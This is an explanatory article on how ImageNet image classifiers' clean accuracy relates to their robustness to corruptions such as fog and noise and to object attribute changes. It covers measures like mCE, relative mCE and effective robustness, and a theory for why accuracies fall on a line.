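# ImageNet accuracy and robustness to image corruptions and object attribute changes

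## What do accuracy, corruption robustness and attribute robustness measure?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of the object in it. Since about 2010, researchers have ranked classifiers largely by how often they correctly name the objects in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Photographs taken in everyday use can be worse than ImageNet's because of rain on the lens or a shaking hand, or they can be sharp but show familiar objects in unfamiliar places. A classifier's robustness is how accurately it names objects despite such changes.

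Classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy usually also do better on blurred, noisy or foggy versions of the same images. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) start from that finding and ask what happens when the object in the image moves, shrinks or gets a new background. The answer depends a good deal on the measure of robustness, because several are in use and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

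### ImageNet and the models

Nearly everyone uses the version of ImageNet from a yearly competition. To build this dataset, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues chose 1,000 classes of object, gathered candidate photographs through image search engines, and paid people online to confirm that each photograph showed the object (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Several people voted on every image, with more votes for classes that are easy to confuse. The team later checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

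The collection has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers generally score their models on the validation images and call these the test set, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does. Clean accuracy, also called top-1 accuracy, is the share of these unmodified images for which the model's top prediction is correct. Clean error is the share for which it is wrong.

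Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, so a high score requires fine distinctions as well as coarse ones. The objects are also large, filling 35.8% of the picture in the average class. This matters for robustness because a picture in which a bird fills only a twentieth of the frame is probably unlike most of the images a model learned from.

Three types of model appear often in this research. Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet from 2012 and the later ResNet-50, slide small filters across the picture, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. Vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches and treat them like the words of a sentence. They have to learn from data most of the spatial structure that convolutional networks have built in. Radford, Kim and colleagues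 (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained an image network and a text network together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet to give matching pictures and captions similar numerical codes.

Zero-shot CLIP classifies ImageNet pictures without any training on ImageNet. Its text network turns each class name into a code, and CLIP chooses the name whose code is closest to the picture's. Fine-tuned CLIP has had further training on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

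### One bird, two kinds of change

A photograph might show a robin on a branch, with leaves behind it. The robin is in the middle and fills about a third of the frame.

A corruption is a change that an algorithm applies to the whole image, such as adding fog, scattering random specks or compressing the file until blocks appear. It alters the pixels of both the robin and the branch but leaves the layout of the scene unchanged.

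An attribute change alters how the object appears in the scene. For example, a robin might stay sharp but be placed against open water, shrunk to a twentieth of the frame, moved to a corner or tilted. The correct label is still "robin" in every case. Li and colleagues give the example of a bird against water. Most birds in the training photographs appear with trees or grass, so a model could have learned to rely on the greenery.

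Corruptions and attribute changes are both distribution shifts, meaning systematic differences between the images a model learned from and the images it has to classify. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes the severities in its test as running "from negligible to pulverizing". Corruption destroys information, so even a perfect classifier would lose some accuracy at the highest severities. Changing the background behind a robin leaves the bird itself untouched, so a wrong answer suggests that the model was using something other than the bird. Shrinking the robin is an intermediate case, because a smaller bird has fewer pixels and less visible detail.

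### Accuracy on changed images and the accuracy drop

A model $f$ has clean accuracy $acc_1(f)$ and accuracy $acc_2(f)$ on the changed images. The simplest measure of robustness is $acc_2(f)$ by itself. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness this way, as the probability of a correct answer averaged over corruptions. Adversarial robustness, often just called "robustness", concerns the worst case instead of the average, which is the smallest change someone could design to fool a particular model.

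The accuracy drop is the difference between the two accuracies, in percentage points:

$$drop(f) = acc_1(f) - acc_2(f)$$

Li and colleagues report this drop in accuracy for ImageNet-E, their set of edited animal photographs, reasoning that attribute changes should have little influence on a robust model. A third option, used in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), is the ratio of accuracy on shifted images to accuracy on ImageNet, which is the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps.

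### Errors relative to AlexNet

Corruptions differ in difficulty. On ImageNet-C, the ImageNet validation images under 15 corruptions at five severities each, AlexNet errs on 56.5% of images with altered brightness and on 92.3% of those with impulse noise (random coloured specks). To put such unequal tests on one footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error by AlexNet's. With $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

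$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction. There is nothing special about AlexNet here; any fixed reference model would serve.

The relative corruption error applies the same ratio to the rise in error over clean images:

$$Relative\ CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{clean}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{AlexNet} - E_{clean}^{AlexNet}\right)}$$

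The relative mCE is the average relative corruption error over the 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich added it because a model with very low clean error can have a lower mCE than a model with higher clean error, even if corruption increases the first model's error much more.

An invented example shows how far the two can part. Suppose AlexNet errs on 44% of clean images and on 80% of images under some corruption, averaged over the five severities. A newer model errs on 24% and 61%. The newer model's corruption error is 61/80, or 76%. Its relative corruption error is (61 − 24)/(80 − 44) = 37/36, or 103%. The same four numbers also give the simpler measures:

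| Measure | AlexNet | Newer model | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 20% | 39% | Newer model |
| Accuracy drop | 36 points | 37 points | AlexNet, barely |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 36% | 51% | Newer model |
| Corruption error | 100% | 76% | Newer model |
| Relative corruption error | 100% | 103% | AlexNet, barely |

So the newer model classifies nearly twice as many corrupted images correctly but is slightly less robust than the older one. The invented figures are close to real ones. ResNet-50, for example, has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%.

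Relative mCE is especially sensitive to mild corruptions because it divides a model's rise in error by AlexNet's, which is small for those corruptions. AlexNet's error on clean images is 43.5%. Brightness changes add only 13 points to it, while impulse noise adds almost 49. One extra point of error therefore raises a model's relative corruption error by 7.7 points under brightness changes, but by only 2 under impulse noise. For example, SqueezeNet, a small network with slightly lower clean error than AlexNet, has a corruption error of 134% under JPEG compression and a relative corruption error of 229%. That single corruption accounts for nearly half of the amount by which SqueezeNet's relative mCE, 117.9%, exceeds AlexNet's 100%. A gap of a few points in relative mCE may reflect one or two mild corruptions more than robustness to corruption in general.

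### Which of two models is more robust?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A's accuracy falls from 0.80 on the standard test to 0.75 on the changed images, while model B's falls from 0.90 to 0.76.

Anyone who only needs right answers on the changed images should pick B, which is one point more accurate on them. But B lost 14 points to the change and A lost 5, and Taori and colleagues would call A more robust because clean accuracy confounds the comparison. B began ten points ahead, so its 0.76 partly reflects that it is a better classifier in general, and only partly how it responds to the change. A ranking by $acc_2$ alone can't separate these two effects.

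The drop in accuracy is also confounded by clean accuracy, because models with higher clean accuracy can lose more. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time both on clean images and in dense fog, so its accuracy drop is zero even though it is useless. We can only tell whether a drop of 14 points from 0.90 is unusual by comparing it with the drops of other models that start at 0.90.

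### Effective and relative robustness

Effective robustness builds in that comparison. Taori and colleagues first take a group of standard models, trained on ImageNet in the usual way with no step aimed at robustness. They had 78 of these. They plot each model's accuracy on the changed images against its clean accuracy and fit a trend. The trend gives a baseline $\beta(x)$: the accuracy on changed images that one expects from a standard model with clean accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model is its distance above that baseline:

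$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

A model on the trend has $\rho = 0$, however accurate it is. A robustness intervention is a training step or design choice meant to raise robustness, such as adding distorted images to the training set. It succeeds on this measure only if it moves the model above the trend.

Two invented baselines illustrate this for A and B. If standard models with A's clean accuracy of 0.80 reach 0.68 on the changed images, and those with B's 0.90 reach 0.80, then A is 7 points above expectation, B is 4 points below, and A is clearly more robust. If the standard models instead reach 0.74 and 0.75 on some other test, A and B are each one point above expectation. Their effective robustness is then equal, and B's larger drop is normal on that test for a model with its clean accuracy. Judging A more robust therefore requires the baseline as well as the two drops.

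High effective robustness is no guarantee of a useful model, since an intervention can ruin clean accuracy and still leave a model above the line for its now modest level. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness. If $f'$ is the model with the intervention and $f$ the same model without it,

$$\tau(f') = acc_2(f') - acc_2(f)$$

Despite the name, this has nothing to do with relative mCE. It is a plain before-and-after comparison on the changed images.

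In their results, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly and 41.6% of corrupted ones, averaged over a wider set of corruptions than ImageNet-C's. An adversarially trained ResNet-50, trained on images with small alterations designed to fool it, gets 57.9% and 31.8%. Standard models with similar clean accuracy do much worse on corrupted images. AlexNet drops from 56.5% to 21.6%, and a version of SqueezeNet from 58.2% to 20.2%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy on corrupted images is therefore about 10 to 12 points higher than expected from its clean accuracy. But its relative robustness is about −10 points, and the ordinary ResNet-50 is the better choice for both clean and corrupted images.

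The same figures show why it is risky to read much into small differences in accuracy drop. AlexNet loses 35.0 points here and ResNet-50 loses 34.5. This reverses the order in the invented example, but the gap is so small that it is fairest to call it a tie.

### The probit scale

Everything about effective robustness hangs on the baseline, so the shape of the trend matters. Accuracy can't go below 0 or above 1, and a quantity with such limits can follow a straight line only over part of its range. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, deal with this by stretching both axes before they fit anything. Their probit scale passes each accuracy $a$ through the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution:

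$$a \mapsto \Phi^{-1}(a)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. An accuracy of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.90 becomes 1.28, and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The step from 0.90 to 0.99 is more than four times as long on this scale as the step from 0.50 to 0.59, which matches the intuition that the last few points of accuracy are the hardest to gain.

Taori and colleagues use a close relative, the logit, $\ln(a/(1-a))$, because it gave them the best straight lines. Miller and colleagues likewise find the trends much more precise on either scale than on ordinary axes. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write out the resulting baseline:

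$$\beta(x) = expit(w \cdot logit(x) + b)$$

where $expit$ undoes the logit, and linear regression on the baseline models supplies the slope $w$ and the offset $b$. Because of that last conversion, effective robustness comes out in ordinary percentage points even though the fitting happens on a stretched scale.

The straightness of the trend on the probit scale may not mean very much. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) compares several fits for ImageNet models. A straight line on ordinary axes already has an $R^2$ of 0.988 (1 would be a perfect fit), though it misses some model by 4.4 points. A line with one bend reaches 0.997, practically the same as the probit fit. The probit scale is convenient and works well, but that doesn't show that anything deep about classifiers is linear.

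The probit transform also doesn't always straighten the relation. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that it does so for datasets without spurious correlations, but that the relation stays curved when some feature goes along with the label without being part of the object. Leaves behind a robin are such a feature. A straight baseline is therefore a riskier assumption for background changes than for fog or noise. If the true trend is curved, some models will appear above or below the baseline only because the baseline is straight.

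### A complication with CLIP

Effective robustness assumes that the clean test matches the models' training data, which isn't true for zero-shot CLIP. Shi and colleagues show how this can mislead by comparing 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The shifted test was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. When ImageNet was the clean test, most of the YFCC models lay above the ImageNet models' trend and appeared more robust, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the clean test used YFCC photographs. Both groups appeared more robust when the clean test differed from their training data because their clean accuracy was lower, so the baseline predicted lower accuracy on the shifted test.

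Their remedy is to predict from both clean accuracies at once, $x$ on one test and $y$ on the other:

$$\beta(x, y) = expit(w_x \cdot logit(x) + w_y \cdot logit(y) + b)$$

Under this baseline the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models shrinks.

Adapting CLIP to ImageNet has a related effect. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's training photographs, clean accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared, mainly because the higher clean accuracy raised the accuracy expected on the shifted sets. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-E both start from ImageNet's own photographs, so comparisons between zero-shot CLIP and models trained on ImageNet need the same care on either test.

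## Do more accurate ImageNet models cope better with corrupted images?

More accurate ImageNet models usually classify more corrupted images correctly. This pattern holds from AlexNet in 2012 to networks that classify more than 80% of clean images correctly. It is less clear whether more accurate models also lose less accuracy when images are noisy or blurred. ResNet-50, for example, loses about as much as AlexNet. Most of the evidence on both points comes from one benchmark, ImageNet-C.

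### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruption algorithms to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The algorithms fall into four groups, and most imitate problems found in real photographs.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (coloured specks, as from bit errors) |
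| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion (a camera moving quickly), zoom (a camera moving towards the object) |
| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens or window, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation (stretching or squeezing small regions), pixelation, JPEG compression |

With five severities for each corruption, every validation image has 75 corrupted versions, which makes 3.75 million images in all. Real fog and snow vary even at the same intensity, so the algorithms vary the corruption where possible, and no two images share the same fog cloud. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. This extra compression can noticeably change a model's accuracy, so Taori and colleagues tested most corruptions twice, once with the published files and once with images generated in memory.

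Researchers are not supposed to train networks on the test's 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich want to measure how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on, and earlier studies had found that a network trained on one kind of blur often fails on another. A network trained on the test's own corruptions would therefore look more robust than it is. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, limits the test to a classifier that "has not and will not train on" ImageNet-C. The 2019 version only discourages such training and asks researchers to state clearly if they did it.

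A network may train on any other collection of images, on the usual cropped and mirrored copies, and on other distortions such as uniform noise. Researchers who want to tune a method before the final test can use four extra corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation.

### From AlexNet to ResNeXt-101

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested convolutional networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. VGG networks are plain stacks of layers. ResNets add shortcuts that skip layers, DenseNets feed each layer's output to many later layers, and ResNeXts split each layer into parallel branches. The number in a network's name is its number of layers.

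| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
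| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The more accurate networks in the table usually have lower mCE. This holds for 51 of the 54 pairs of networks with different clean errors. In the three exceptions, the networks are less than three points apart in clean error.

Relative mCE counts only the rise in error over clean images. Every VGG and ResNet in the table scores worse than AlexNet on this measure, although their clean errors are 12 to 20 points lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that accuracy gains mostly explain the better mCE scores, and that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed".

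The figures for individual corruptions show how both results can be true. ResNet-50's errors below are its corruption error multiplied by AlexNet's error rate.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%) | Rise over clean, AlexNet (points) | Rise over clean, ResNet-50 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 57 | 32 | 13 | 8 |
| Fog | 82 | 54 | 38 | 30 |
| Gaussian noise | 89 | 71 | 45 | 47 |
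| Frosted glass blur | 83 | 74 | 39 | 50 |
| JPEG compression | 61 | 47 | 17 | 23 |
| Elastic transformation | 65 | 55 | 21 | 31 |
| Average of all 15 | 79 | 61 | 35 | 37 |

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet under all 15 corruptions, but its error rate rises less than AlexNet's under only five of them: brightness, fog, contrast, defocus blur and frost. Elastic transformation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 31 percentage points and AlexNet's by 21, but ResNet-50 still classifies 45% of the images correctly, compared with 35% for AlexNet.

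This comparison favors AlexNet because it has less accuracy to lose. On the average corruption, ResNet-50 keeps about half of its clean accuracy and AlexNet keeps about 37%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich raised a ResNet-50's accuracy without changing the network. They had it classify five crops of each picture, taken from the corners and the centre, along with their mirror images, and averaged the ten predictions. mCE improved no faster than accuracy did.

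### Networks that break the order

VGG-19 has a lower clean error than ResNet-18, 27.6% against 30.2%, but a worse mCE, 88.9% against 84.7%. The two perform almost equally on brightness changes, and VGG-19 does slightly better on fog. It falls behind mainly on pixelated images, misclassifying about 73% of them, against about 57% for ResNet-18. VGG-19 is slightly worse than AlexNet on these images, although its clean error is nearly 16 points lower. A network can evidently learn to classify sharp photographs well by relying on fine detail that pixelation removes.

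DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but does better on corrupted ones, with an mCE 3.3 points lower. Its error rate also rises less when images are corrupted, with a relative mCE 12.2 points lower.

Both exceptions appear again in the results of Taori and colleagues, who averaged over more kinds of corruption. DenseNet-121 classifies 43.5% of their corrupted images correctly, compared with 41.6% for ResNet-50, and ResNet-18 classifies 35.0% correctly, compared with 32.4% for VGG-19. Chance differences between test images therefore probably don't explain either exception.

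Beyond ResNet-50, mCE falls much faster than clean error. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell by 19.6 points and mCE by 23.3, or 1.2 points of mCE for each point of clean error. Between ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, clean error fell by only 2.9 points but mCE fell by 14.5, a ratio of five to one. Relative mCE fell from 105.0% to 80.1% over the same step, so corruption raises ResNeXt-101's error less than AlexNet's.

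Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute better robustness to network size and to the way DenseNets and ResNeXts combine features from many layers or branches. DenseNet-161 supports the explanation based on size, since it is a larger network with the same design as DenseNet-121 and has an mCE 7 points lower. They also tested whether simpler networks might be more robust, using CondenseNet, which is made small by removing many of its connections. It had a clean error of 26.3% and an mCE of 80.8%, well behind DenseNet-121. A still smaller version was worse on both measures.

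Size can't be the whole explanation, though. DenseNet-121 is more robust than ResNet-50, even though it has about 8 million adjustable parameters and ResNet-50 has about 25 million. Two multiscale designs, which process coarse and fine versions of the picture side by side, also do better than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, with mCEs of 73.3% and 73.6%, although their clean error is slightly higher at 24.6%.

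### How tight is the link?

Eleven networks are too few to measure how strong a trend is. Taori and colleagues report clean and corrupted accuracy for roughly 80 standard models. Their corrupted accuracy is an average over ImageNet-C's 15 main corruptions, its four extra ones and greyscale. AlexNet, at the bottom, gets 56.5% of clean images and 21.6% of corrupted images right. PNASNet-5, near the top, gets 82.7% and 61.8%.

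In a straight-line fit to the standard models in their published table, clean accuracy accounts for about 87% of the variation in corrupted accuracy ($r^2 \approx 0.87$). Each additional percentage point of clean accuracy goes with about 1.7 more points on corrupted images, and the typical model lies about 4 points from the line. The relationship is strong but looser than the one for ImageNetV2's new photographs, where Taori and colleagues report an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding.

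Four points either way leaves room for large differences between models of nearly equal clean accuracy:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 78.8 | 51.7 |
| FixResNet-50 (version 2) | 79.1 | 43.3 |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 80.2 | 52.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AutoAugment | 84.3 | 62.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with RandAugment | 84.7 | 69.1 |

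FixResNet-50 is a ResNet-50 adjusted for objects appearing at different sizes in training and testing. Without the final adjustment, it classifies 77.0% of clean images and 44.7% of corrupted images correctly. The first version of that adjustment raises clean accuracy to 79.0% but lowers corrupted accuracy to 43.3%.

The two EfficientNets have the same architecture, but their training procedures alter the images differently. Taori and colleagues count both as standard because neither procedure was designed for robustness. The 6-point gap between them suggests that the training procedure affects accuracy on corrupted images separately from clean accuracy, and that differences in training explain some of the scatter around the line.

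### Some corruptions follow clean accuracy more closely than others

An average over corruptions can hide some for which the link is weak. Miller and colleagues fitted each corruption separately on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, using hundreds of models. On the probit scale, clean accuracy predicts accuracy in fog almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.990. The $R^2$ is 0.940 for brightness and about as high or higher for snow, frost, defocus blur and elastic transformation. But it is only 0.44 for Gaussian noise of the same strength in every direction, so two models with the same clean accuracy can differ widely on these noisy images.

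These figures probably understate the link for ImageNet. Miller and colleagues plotted both collections and found that results for many corruptions fall closer to a straight line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, though they don't establish why.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's results show a similar split between corruptions on ImageNet, though with far fewer networks. They list separate scores for seven: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, the three VGGs and the two ResNets. For fog and brightness changes, the seven rank exactly as they do by clean error. Pixelation reverses the most pairs, five of 21, followed by frosted glass and elastic transformation with three each. Each of the three noise types reverses two. So someone choosing a network could rely on the ImageNet score more safely for foggy images than for low-resolution ones.

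### A billion Instagram photographs

By 2019, the strongest ImageNet-C results came from networks trained on far more data than ImageNet. Facebook had trained several ResNeXt networks on about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) compared four of these with a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet. One of the four had the same architecture as the ImageNet-only network, so only the training data could explain a difference between those two.

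| ResNeXt-101 version | Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32x8d | ImageNet | 79.3 | 66.6 | 91.1 |
| 32x8d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 82.2 | 51.7 | 65.6 |
| 32x16d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 84.2 | 48.8 | 65.0 |
| 32x32d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 85.1 | 47.0 | 63.8 |
| 32x48d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 85.4 | 45.7 | 61.8 |

The Instagram images raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points and lowered mCE by 14.9 points and relative mCE by 25.5. Enlarging the network added another 3.2 points of clean accuracy but lowered relative mCE by only 3.8, so most of the improvement in relative mCE came with the Instagram images. The best earlier mCE that Orhan lists is 60.4%, for a network trained with patches of Gaussian noise. Orhan argued that ImageNet-C is a better measure of progress than the ImageNet score because robustness improved so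 much more than clean accuracy.

Measurements by Taori and colleagues show that a large part of the improvement in Orhan's table is what one would expect from any network that reached 82 or 83% accuracy on clean images. The smallest Instagram network classifies 82.7% of clean images and 60.8% of corrupted images correctly. PNASNet-5, which was trained only on ImageNet, has the same clean accuracy and classifies 61.8% of corrupted images correctly. NASNet-A-Large, another network designed by automated search, scores 82.5% and 61.7%. The Instagram network is much more robust than the same architecture without the extra data, but no more robust than the best standard networks of equal accuracy.

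The extra data, a billion pictures from Instagram, very likely included many blurred, dark and heavily compressed ones, so the network's training probably included some of the kinds of damage that ImageNet-C tests. The rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions permits this, since nobody applied the test's own algorithms to the pictures.

### Newer models

The standard models in that comparison are all convolutional networks from 2020 or earlier. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) studied 27 ImageNet models, including vision transformers and more recent convolutional networks. They wanted to predict how models rank on changed images from clean images alone. Their score compares a model's outputs on 2,000 pairs of images from the same class with its outputs on 2,000 pairs from different classes. A model scores high if its outputs vary little within a class and a lot between classes.

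The score still helps predict the ranking on ImageNet-C after controlling for clean accuracy, with a partial rank correlation of 0.662. If clean accuracy alone determined the order of these 27 models, the score would not improve the prediction. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy therefore still differ systematically on corrupted images, and the order by clean accuracy is only approximate for newer designs too. The correlation compares ranks, though, so the underlying differences in accuracy could be small.

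Noise also remains a problem for models trained on web-scale data. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy falls visibly under Gaussian noise from severity 3 and under shot noise from severity 4. No other corruption caused consistent drops across several versions of the image network. The drops were largest at severity 5, which *SwordBench* leaves out of its main experiments because it changes the pictures too drastically. ImageNet-C's usual score, mCE, gives severity 5 the same weight as the other levels, so it partly reflects images that some researchers now consider too damaged to be a fair test.

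### Does higher accuracy also mean a smaller loss?

"More accurate models are more robust to corruption" can mean that they classify more corrupted images correctly, or that they lose less accuracy when images are corrupted. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. Among the standard models of Taori and colleagues, clean accuracy accounts for about 87% of the variation in corrupted accuracy but only about half of the variation in the accuracy drop. Likewise, among the networks of Hendrycks and Dietterich, the more accurate network has the lower mCE in 51 of 54 pairs but the lower relative mCE in only 42.

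Among networks up to the accuracy of ResNet-50, the drop in accuracy on corrupted images does not consistently rise or fall as clean accuracy increases. It is 35 points for AlexNet, 40 for VGG-11 and VGG-19, and 35 for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet drop only 31 points, although both are less accurate than ResNet-50. The networks with the smallest drops all classify more than 80% of clean images correctly. One of them, PNASNet-5, drops 21 points.

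Some of these networks' advantage could be automatic, because the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy tends to shrink as both approach 100%. The probit scale gives a rough check because it stretches differences near the top of the range. On this scale, the gap is 0.95 for AlexNet, 0.92 for ResNet-50 and 0.65 for PNASNet-5. AlexNet and ResNet-50 are still nearly equal, and PNASNet-5 still loses less than either.

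Even among the more accurate models, clean accuracy is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses on corrupted images. Xception and FixResNet-50 both classify about 79% of clean images correctly, but with corruption one loses 27 percentage points and the other 36.

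## Why would accuracy and robustness rise together?

A distribution shift could easily scramble the ranking of classifiers. Two networks with the same clean accuracy may have learned different features, and fog or a new camera might ruin one set of features and spare the other. Older theory allows for this. It says only that a model's accuracies on the original images, $D$, and the shifted images, $D'$, can't differ by more than some measure of the distance between them:

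$$|acc_1(f) - acc_2(f)| \leq d(D, D')$$

When the distance is large, almost any accuracy on the shifted images satisfies the bound. Measured accuracies are much more orderly.

### One line for many kinds of model

Miller and colleagues plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on shifted tests against their accuracy on the original tests, with both on the probit scale. On ImageNetV2, 219 ImageNet models fell almost exactly on a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. The fit was nearly as close for several other shifts.

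| Original test | What the shifted test changes | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, collected like the originals | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | New photographs, collected like the originals | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered household objects | New background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
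| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Of these tests, the one with new background textures is most similar to an attribute change, but the models in it estimate an object's position and orientation instead of classifying the object.

On CIFAR-10, methods much older than deep networks, such as nearest neighbours, lie on the same line as the networks. Miller and colleagues also varied the depth of a ResNet and its training settings, tested it after each of 350 passes through the data, and trained it on as few as 1,000 of the 50,000 images. Its accuracy changed in each case, but it stayed on the line. A ResNet stopped early therefore does about as well on the shifted test as a weaker method with the same clean accuracy.

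*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives a simple example of how a linear relationship between accuracies on two tests could arise. Suppose both tests mix easy and hard images in different proportions, and a model's accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of its accuracy on the easy ones. Each test's overall accuracy is then a linear function of accuracy on the easy images, so the two overall accuracies are linear functions of each other. The example doesn't explain why accuracy on hard images should follow accuracy on easy ones so closely.

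### A theory with two classes

Miller and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which the line can be proved. An image is a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and its class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Images of class $+1$ scatter around a mean $\mu$ and those of class $-1$ around $-\mu$, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

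The shift changes the mean and the spread:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

An $\alpha$ below 1 brings the two classes closer together, and a $\gamma$ above 1 adds noise. $\Delta$ is a random vector of length 1, and $\beta$ sets how far the shift moves the means in that direction.

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers, $\theta^\top x$, and answers with its sign. It is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. That quantity follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|$, so

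$$acc_1(\theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

The probit transform undoes $\Phi$ and leaves the fraction inside, which is the strength of the classifier's signal divided by its noise. This is why the probit scale suits the problem. Putting $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ in place of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ gives the probit accuracy under the shift:

$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_2(\theta)) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_1(\theta)) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

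The first term on the right is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second is the error, and it depends on how well the classifier's weights line up with the random direction $\Delta$. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, and the overlap is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The theorem makes this precise. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

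$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(acc_2(\theta)) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_1(\theta))\right| \leq \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

With 100,000 dimensions, the overlap between $\theta$ and $\Delta$ stays below 0.009 with 95% probability. The limit rises only to 0.014 if it has to hold for 219 classifiers at once.

The slope depends on the shift, not the classifier. Training length, the amount of data and the training settings can change only $\theta$, and both accuracies depend on $\theta$ through the same fraction. Changing these choices therefore moves a classifier along the line, as in the experiments.

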